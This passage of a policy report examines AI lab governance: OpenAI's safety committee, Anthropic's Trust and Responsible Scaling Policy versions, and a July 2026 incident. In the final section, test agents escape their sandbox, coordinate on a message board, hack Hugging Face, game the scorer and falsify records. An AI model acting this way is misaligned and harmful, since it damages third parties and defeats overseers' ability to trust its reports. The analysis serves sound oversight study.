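How much Altman's dismissal had to do with safety is disputed. Jurors in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman watched recorded testimony from Toner and McCauley, according to Courthouse News. Toner said that safety became less of a priority as OpenAI added a profit-making side. McCauley said that a series of smaller interactions gave her "real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not worries about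 product safety. The episode tested whether a board could overrule staff and investors, but because the board's motives are disputed, it is weaker evidence on whether a board could do so to prevent a danger.

The episode also wasn't a fair test of every possible board. The directors explained themselves badly and gave Microsoft almost no warning. A board with a clear, public account of a dangerous model might have kept more of the staff on its side. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also one of the most provocative things a board can do. Holding back one model for six weeks threatens far fewer people's jobs and shares, so a narrow veto may be easier to use than the power to dismiss.

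### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member at first, but Peters reported in The Verge that he had left by September, when the Committee took on its present oversight role. The Decoder lists the members at that point as Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former senior lawyer at Sony.

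Company leaders brief the Committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. According to OpenAI (2025), a separate internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The Committee therefore gets most of its information from the people whose work it judges. Evaluators inside OpenAI could become another source of information, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a procedure for disputes with them.

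The Committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. California's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed:

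- The Committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company must give it by contract "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all of its board and committee meetings.

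Delaware obtained similar terms. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including the Committee's chair, who did not sit on the company's board. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

These terms make the Committee less voluntary than almost any other safety measure at a laboratory. OpenAI can't end the agreement with California without the state's consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI promised that the Committee would keep its authority, but it also promised to notify California before any material change to it, which suggests that both sides thought a change was possible.

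Kolter testified at the same trial in May 2026 that the Committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." He added that its requests for more information had often caused delays as well, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that an oversight body inside a laboratory can delay a product. It appears in a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers and advocates who opposed much of the restructuring.

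It is hard to say how much Kolter's account proves, because he didn't identify the models, and the length of the delays and the reasons for them are not public. Perhaps OpenAI hasn't pushed back because it respects the Committee, or perhaps the Committee has only asked for things that were easy to grant. "Requested" is also an odd word, because the Committee can give orders. If OpenAI agrees to every request, nobody can tell whether the Committee was asking or using its veto.

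In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't stay reliably within the limits of what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave this explanation in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, which doesn't mention the Committee. Managers may have made the decision alone. If so, it reflects well on them but doesn't show what would happen if they wanted to release a model and the Committee objected.

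Not For Private Gain raises two larger doubts, one of which is about the scope of the approval right. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so it is unclear how far the right extends to training and testing, where the Hugging Face incident began. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the Committee is overseeing the investigation.

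The other doubt is whether the Committee has enough staff to oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation. Under California's terms, however, the company must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is needed.

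But the Foundation's board is mostly the company's board. When Not For Private Gain wrote its review, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced a second, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on model testing for the US government. He also joined the Committee, which makes it much better equipped to argue with OpenAI's engineers. Christiano will keep his government job but take no part there in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations, which is a small loss for the government.

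Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the restructuring. If one of them halts a release on the Foundation's behalf, they must also deal with the lost revenue as a director of the company. The *Report Card* also lists directors' private interests in OpenAI's business partners, including Altman's and D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The rule that directors must consider only the mission is meant to deal with such conflicts, but it is very hard to enforce because a director who wants to protect revenue can say that the model is safe enough.

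### A trust that chooses the directors

Anthropic's founders took a different approach and let outsiders choose directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. To keep investors from replacing directors who take that purpose seriously, the company created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees use this stock to elect a growing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

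The Trust is meant to have five trustees, with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and no trustee has a financial stake in it, according to Anthropic. The trustees also advise the board and management. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, calls the Trust opaque and reports that it names four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions.

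Anthropic's trustees seem to have mostly indirect power to stop decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in Anthropic's IPO prospectus that lets them dismiss Dario Amodei directly. They would have to replace directors, and the new directors would then have to vote to dismiss him. Stopping a model would presumably work the same way. This could take weeks, and it depends on directors who owe their duties to the company and don't have to follow the trustees' instructions.

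The Trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, examines the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood in early October, before the share sale. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors whom the Trust had elected (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected). Because the chief executive breaks ties, the Trust's directors would have lost a 3–3 vote against him, even though they were supposed to oversee him. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but until they did, they had less control than most descriptions of the Trust suggest.

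The Trust has one clear veto, which protects its existence by preventing its special share from becoming an ordinary share without its consent. As loops notes, the certificate gives shareholders no other way to override the Trust. But the agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, and loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

The sale of shares to the public also gives power to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who together get 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use this block, so four of the seven could presumably direct it. This protects Anthropic from outside investors who dislike delays, but it places no check on the founders, who also have a lot to lose from a delay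 because each held more than 240 million shares at the end of September.

The Trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. However, both members of the board's new safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, owe their seats to the Trust.

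There seems to be no public case of the Trust removing a director or of its directors outvoting management. The Trust could have more trouble than OpenAI's board had in 2023, because Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, some 17 times what OpenAI was worth when its staff revolted. *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (The Irish Times, 2026) also predicts that the company will spend years asking investors for patience while it burns billions. Anthropic has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so a delay should shock them less. But the warning won't stop employees with valuable shares from siding with management, which is the same pressure that defeated OpenAI's board.

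### When advice is worth having

I think advisory bodies can be useful even without a veto. Laboratories employ few specialists in adolescent psychology, and a council is a cheap way to consult eight people who know things the staff don't. Advisers without power are also less threatening than a regulator, so a company can show them a half-finished plan and hear their objections while it is still easy to change. OpenAI says that it informally consulted many of the people who later joined its council while it was developing parental controls. This kind of help rarely makes the news because nobody is fighting about it.

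Experts can also be wrong, or right about a risk and wrong about what to do. Altman argued for adult mode on the grounds that OpenAI should treat adult users like adults, and a psychologist has no special authority on how much freedom adults should have. Advisers also don't bear the consequences of excessive caution. If each of them could block a product, companies would probably choose more compliant advisers.

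Advice works best when the company asks for it before deciding, and when the advisers see the same data as the decision-makers. OpenAI had already decided to proceed when the Well-Being council met in January, which is roughly the worst time to ask for advice. It also helps if the company has to explain in writing why it rejected a recommendation. Advisers can speak candidly in private while the company is working on a plan, but if their recommendations never become public, that privacy hides any disagreement.

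None of this is enough when the advisers are right, the company disagrees, and the harm would be severe and irreversible. In those cases, someone outside management, either a committee like OpenAI's or a public authority, needs a veto and enough staff and information to know when to use it.

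## Written safety frameworks and the promise to stop

A committee with a veto still has to decide when to use it, and that decision is hardest just before a launch. A safety framework is an attempt to make the decision before anyone knows which model will have the dangerous abilities or how much money that model could earn. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar.

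### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow roughly the same five steps. The version of the policy that Anthropic used from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), is a good example because it spells them all out:

1. **Name a danger.** One of Anthropic's was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another was AI that does AI research by itself.
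2. **Set a capability threshold.** The lower threshold for weapons was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
3. **Test the model.** Staff ran a quick check first. They did a full assessment if the model had four times the effective compute of the last one they had fully assessed, or if six months of smaller improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure of computing power that counts better training methods as if they were extra hardware.
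4. **Apply safeguards.** A model above the lower weapons threshold needed a set of protections called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. These had to make the model hard to misuse and make its weights hard for criminals, terrorists and most other attackers to steal.
5. **Decide.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judged whether the safeguards were good enough. If they chose to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

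Under the policy, if staff couldn't show that a model was well below a threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same protection, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those weren't good enough, it had to withdraw the model or, when the risk was theft, delete the weights. It also had to pause training any equally capable model until the company's security was good enough.

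Tests happen at intervals, so a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next. Anthropic's (2023) solution was to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to set off the alarm at a sixth of the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm goes off at 100. A model that passes a test at 99 units can reach at most 4 × 99 = 396 units before the next test. That test sets off the alarm while the model is still well short of 600, so staff have time to finish the tests.

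Nobody could measure the buffer. After the first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right for the models of 2024. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold buffer. It also extended the time limit between tests from three months to six, because the shorter limit had pushed teams to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones.

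### The promise to pause before 2026

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which is useful because a company that needs next quarter's revenue to survive can't pause for long.

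The original exception was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

Later versions included a form of that excuse. By May 2025 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add only a little to the overall risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. But the opening summary still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic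 harm without adequate safeguards. People who read only the summary would have thought the promise was much firmer than it was.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections among its own plans. Stronger security, meant to stop even states from stealing model weights, is now only a recommendation for the industry.

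Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. In version 3.0, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The table shows these promises, a weaker one, and the case they leave out.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
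| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No promise to delay |

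A promise would be most useful in the last situation, because that is when a company has the most reason to cut corners.

Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only a higher threshold. The removal looks bad, although Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues.

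### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments", but says it will grade its own progress and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By April it had met two goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a research project is much easier than getting a result from it, so the more detailed goals that replaced the security research goal will be a better test.

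Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create most of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This strengthens the Trust's role, since the 2025 policy only required Anthropic to consult the Trust before lowering its safeguards.

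Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. In February, none of its models required this, although Anthropic (2026) said it was already running pilots. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see an almost complete report and may publish their criticisms, but they can't delay a model.

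Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 made it explicit that the company could still pause in situations the policy didn't cover. In the July text, the company says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which states an intention but doesn't bind it. Version 3.2 let the Trust order an outside review at any time and approve the reviewers, so management no longer controls whether a review happens. Version 3.4 narrowed employees' access to the complete report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now guarantees it to at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 promised it to all staff with regular clearance. The rest of those staff get a lightly edited copy.

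Anthropic also rewrote the definition of a highly capable model, on which the promises to delay and the compulsory review both depend. The July version applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, a year contains two years' progress, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81.

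The threshold isn't met if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other things slow down enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may continue as it is. But models could then be doing a large share of the company's research without triggering either promise to delay.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

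Anthropic says the old policy worked in some ways. It made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. To meet the ASL-3 requirements, they developed better classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic activated those protections in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first policy.

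But the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company that is unsure whether it has crossed a threshold can add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did, but it will struggle to persuade rivals and governments to do the same.

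Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models became this capable, but they weren't. The strongest safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND said its highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to make them easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

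These reasons support the argument that voluntary work becomes less adequate as models improve. The tests became less informative, their results came too late, and Anthropic expected the next safeguards to be too expensive to adopt alone. Anthropic has an interest in giving these reasons, because they also excuse it from a difficult promise. But it would be strange for a company to invent the problem with the tests, since that problem weakens its own safety claims.

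Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, report another argument for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. They mostly accept Anthropic's case, although they disliked the new version at first. They are mainly concerned that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a strong public signal, while a report of unacceptable risk would get much less attention if the launch went ahead anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

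They were less troubled than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought an honest account of what the company will do was better than a promise it would break. They still wanted more from the company, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, board approval before it deployed models above a certain level, and stronger support for regulation. Amodei's call in June for compulsory testing partly met the last request.

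Some critics argue that the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. The 2023 text made no exception for ordinary competition, which supports their view. Anthropic's account fits the 2025 text better, though the supporting language is in the footnotes.

Replacing the promise also weakens the incentive to build good safeguards. Anthropic itself says the old policy produced better safeguards because launches depended on them. The Roadmap's goals are public, and missing one would be embarrassing, but it wouldn't delay a launch. Publicity may be enough, but Anthropic is relying on it for the more dangerous models.

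### Why a company would rather not pause alone

Two companies, A and B, can illustrate the collective action problem that Anthropic describes. Each has a model that might be dangerous and can either pause for safety work or continue. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the companies, with A's result first.

| | B pauses | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
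| **A goes on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both companies continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

Now suppose that somebody imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that goes on:

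| | B pauses | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A goes on** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B pauses, A now gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and −1 by continuing. Pausing is better in both cases, so both companies pause.

Going on was worth 1 more than pausing, so any certain penalty above 1 would have made pausing the better choice. An uncertain penalty has to be larger. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, a penalty of 2 has an expected value of 2*p*, which is greater than 1 only if *p* is more than one half. The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A pauses and gets 0 while B goes on and gets 4. A company that promises to pause whatever its rivals do is in much the same position as A, because its promise penalizes only itself for going on.

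A promise to match the other company can also work. Suppose A will pause if B pauses and go on if B goes on, and B believes this. B can then get 3 by pausing or 1 by going on, so it pauses. Anthropic's promise to match rivals with strong safety measures uses the same logic. But A has to see what B is doing, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information. The promise also requires strong evidence about every rival near the frontier, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

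Real companies differ from the ones in the table. They make this choice repeatedly, so if a company continues training today, nobody may trust it next time. They can pause one training run and continue with others, and a company with a long lead loses little by waiting a month. Customers and staff may also reward caution. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training in 2026 while rivals continued, so pausing alone can't always be as bad as it looks in the table.

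The most important difference is that, in the table, both companies survive if they go on. A company that expected its model to cause a disaster, and to ruin the company too, would pause even if its rival didn't. The decision to pause therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the company believes its model is. Ambiguous tests are harmful because they make it easier for the company to believe what is convenient. The table also leaves out everyone outside the two companies, who may suffer most of the damage.

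### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the company described that treatment as a precaution.

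On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level. OpenAI announced the designation on 1 September and began the release two days later, starting with a limited group of organisations and planning to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

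The threshold seems to have made a difference. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, applied stricter controls inside the company before the release, and kept the most dangerous abilities from most users, all of which a good framework should achieve. Astra is also a harder test than the ASL-3 protections of 2025, because OpenAI restricted a flagship model that it badly wanted to sell.

But OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning. It found a way to sell the model without its full cyber abilities, which is much cheaper than withholding it entirely. The Hugging Face incident had happened only a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI might have tightened its controls after that even without a framework, so it is hard to say how much of the caution came from the threshold. OpenAI also decided for itself that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough.

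### Twelve frameworks compared

Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the most detailed frameworks, so they may give too favourable a picture of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) examined all twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, turned risk management principles from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria. They scored every framework on each criterion, and gave a reason, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each score.

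Anthropic came top with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
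| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting and measuring limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The imaginary company would score three times the median without inventing anything. The gap is largest in governance, where companies could borrow from other industries. It is smallest in analysis, where even the best company hasn't worked out what to do. More effort would therefore improve governance a lot, but analysis also needs research.

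Companies did worst on finding dangers nobody has thought of yet, and most scored close to zero. Their frameworks concentrate on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The companies' plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do.

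Independent checks were also rare. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and no other company scored more than 25%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", but it was unclear who would make the final decision.

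Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies still learning to manage risk than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. A flexible policy lets staff replace a bad test or threshold, as Anthropic did with its sixfold buffer. But if a company can decide later what a promise means, outsiders can't tell whether the company has broken it. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without explaining why, though Anthropic keeps a public record of its changes. The vagueness matters more now that some laws require companies to publish frameworks.

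Like the scores for the 2023 pledges, these scores measure what the companies wrote, not how safe they are. The standard came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. The researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced about two months later, so the score doesn't apply to version 3.0.

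The larger gap is in the evidence about whether the frameworks work. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence of how well such measures reduce risk in practice. They also warn that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. Every threshold depends on such tests. The companies have most of the information that could fill this gap, including how often test results have delayed a launch and how often safeguards have failed after launch.

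## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI and outside investigators later published more than 120 pages about the attack, so the public has an unusually detailed account of how a laboratory's safeguards failed and what it did next.

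The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide how well the models could attack. The agents were supposed to work separately in sealed environments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

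### From the first warnings to the attack

OpenAI set out most of the following dates in a technical report on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to get around limits on internet access and begin leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices both the notes and the internet use |
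| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the shared service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity; staff discover the break-in and take the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
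| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible; it tells Hugging Face and stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

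The agents got into Hugging Face using login credentials exposed on the internet and flaws in the company's software. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also misused an account at another online service and an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

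None of this was part of the test. Many of the agents had tasks that seemed impossible, so they looked for ways to get a passing score without completing them.

### What failed before the attack

The test environment gave the agents a reason to cheat and a way to cooperate. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and OpenAI gave some of them far more time to reason than its customers can buy, to measure the most they could do.

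OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and on models that its staff used internally, which it considered the riskiest.

OpenAI already offered its customers a safeguard that could have helped, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. When staff later ran it on records of the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions, though these experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself. A test of a model's full abilities can leave on the safeguards that only monitor the model, although it has to switch off those that make the model refuse.

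Better monitoring alone would not have fixed the worst mistake. On 27 June the alarm went off and staff traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The people at OpenAI who knew about the danger were not the ones with the authority to stop the test. The company says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents, even though another team had seen similar activity in May.

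The staff on call deserve some sympathy, because hacking tests produce strange network activity and they didn't know what would happen two weeks later. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also discovered the attack late. It learned of its own role nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face and a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The agents set off the alert of 19 July by what they were doing to OpenAI's own systems, not by attacking Hugging Face. If they had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

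### What worked afterwards

OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containing the agents on the day it understood what had happened, and informed the public the next day. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, but on 29 July staff found and shut down another version from the same family. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

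OpenAI deserves only limited credit for disclosing the attack, because Hugging Face had already made it public and was close to identifying the source. OpenAI deserves more credit for its disclosures about May and June, which revealed that its staff had seen the warnings and let the test continue. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, and publishing it was embarrassing and legally risky.

### What the outside investigators could see

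OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On their first visits they had about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and written reasoning, that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

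Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. More than 90% of the agents that had already been on the board for some hours quickly took part. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but they joined because it might help other agents cheat.

The outside inquiry found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were especially worried that it would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the tasks properly, a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. This contradicted some earlier accounts, including a July article in Fortune (2026), which said that the models were looking for the answers to the test and might not have considered their work cheating.

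The difference in motive matters because an agent that learns to fool the scorer could pass many tests, while stealing answers helps it pass only one. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small ways. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own graders and monitors saw. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying these records were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But a false record can mislead anyone who later relies on it. The agents' deception also extended beyond their own records. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a false, harmless-looking description.

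OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The investigators did not examine the warnings in May, how training had produced the agents' behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were effective. Outsiders carefully checked what the agents did, but nobody independent has published a similar check of the company's actions, so everything publicly known about how OpenAI's staff handled the alarms comes from OpenAI.

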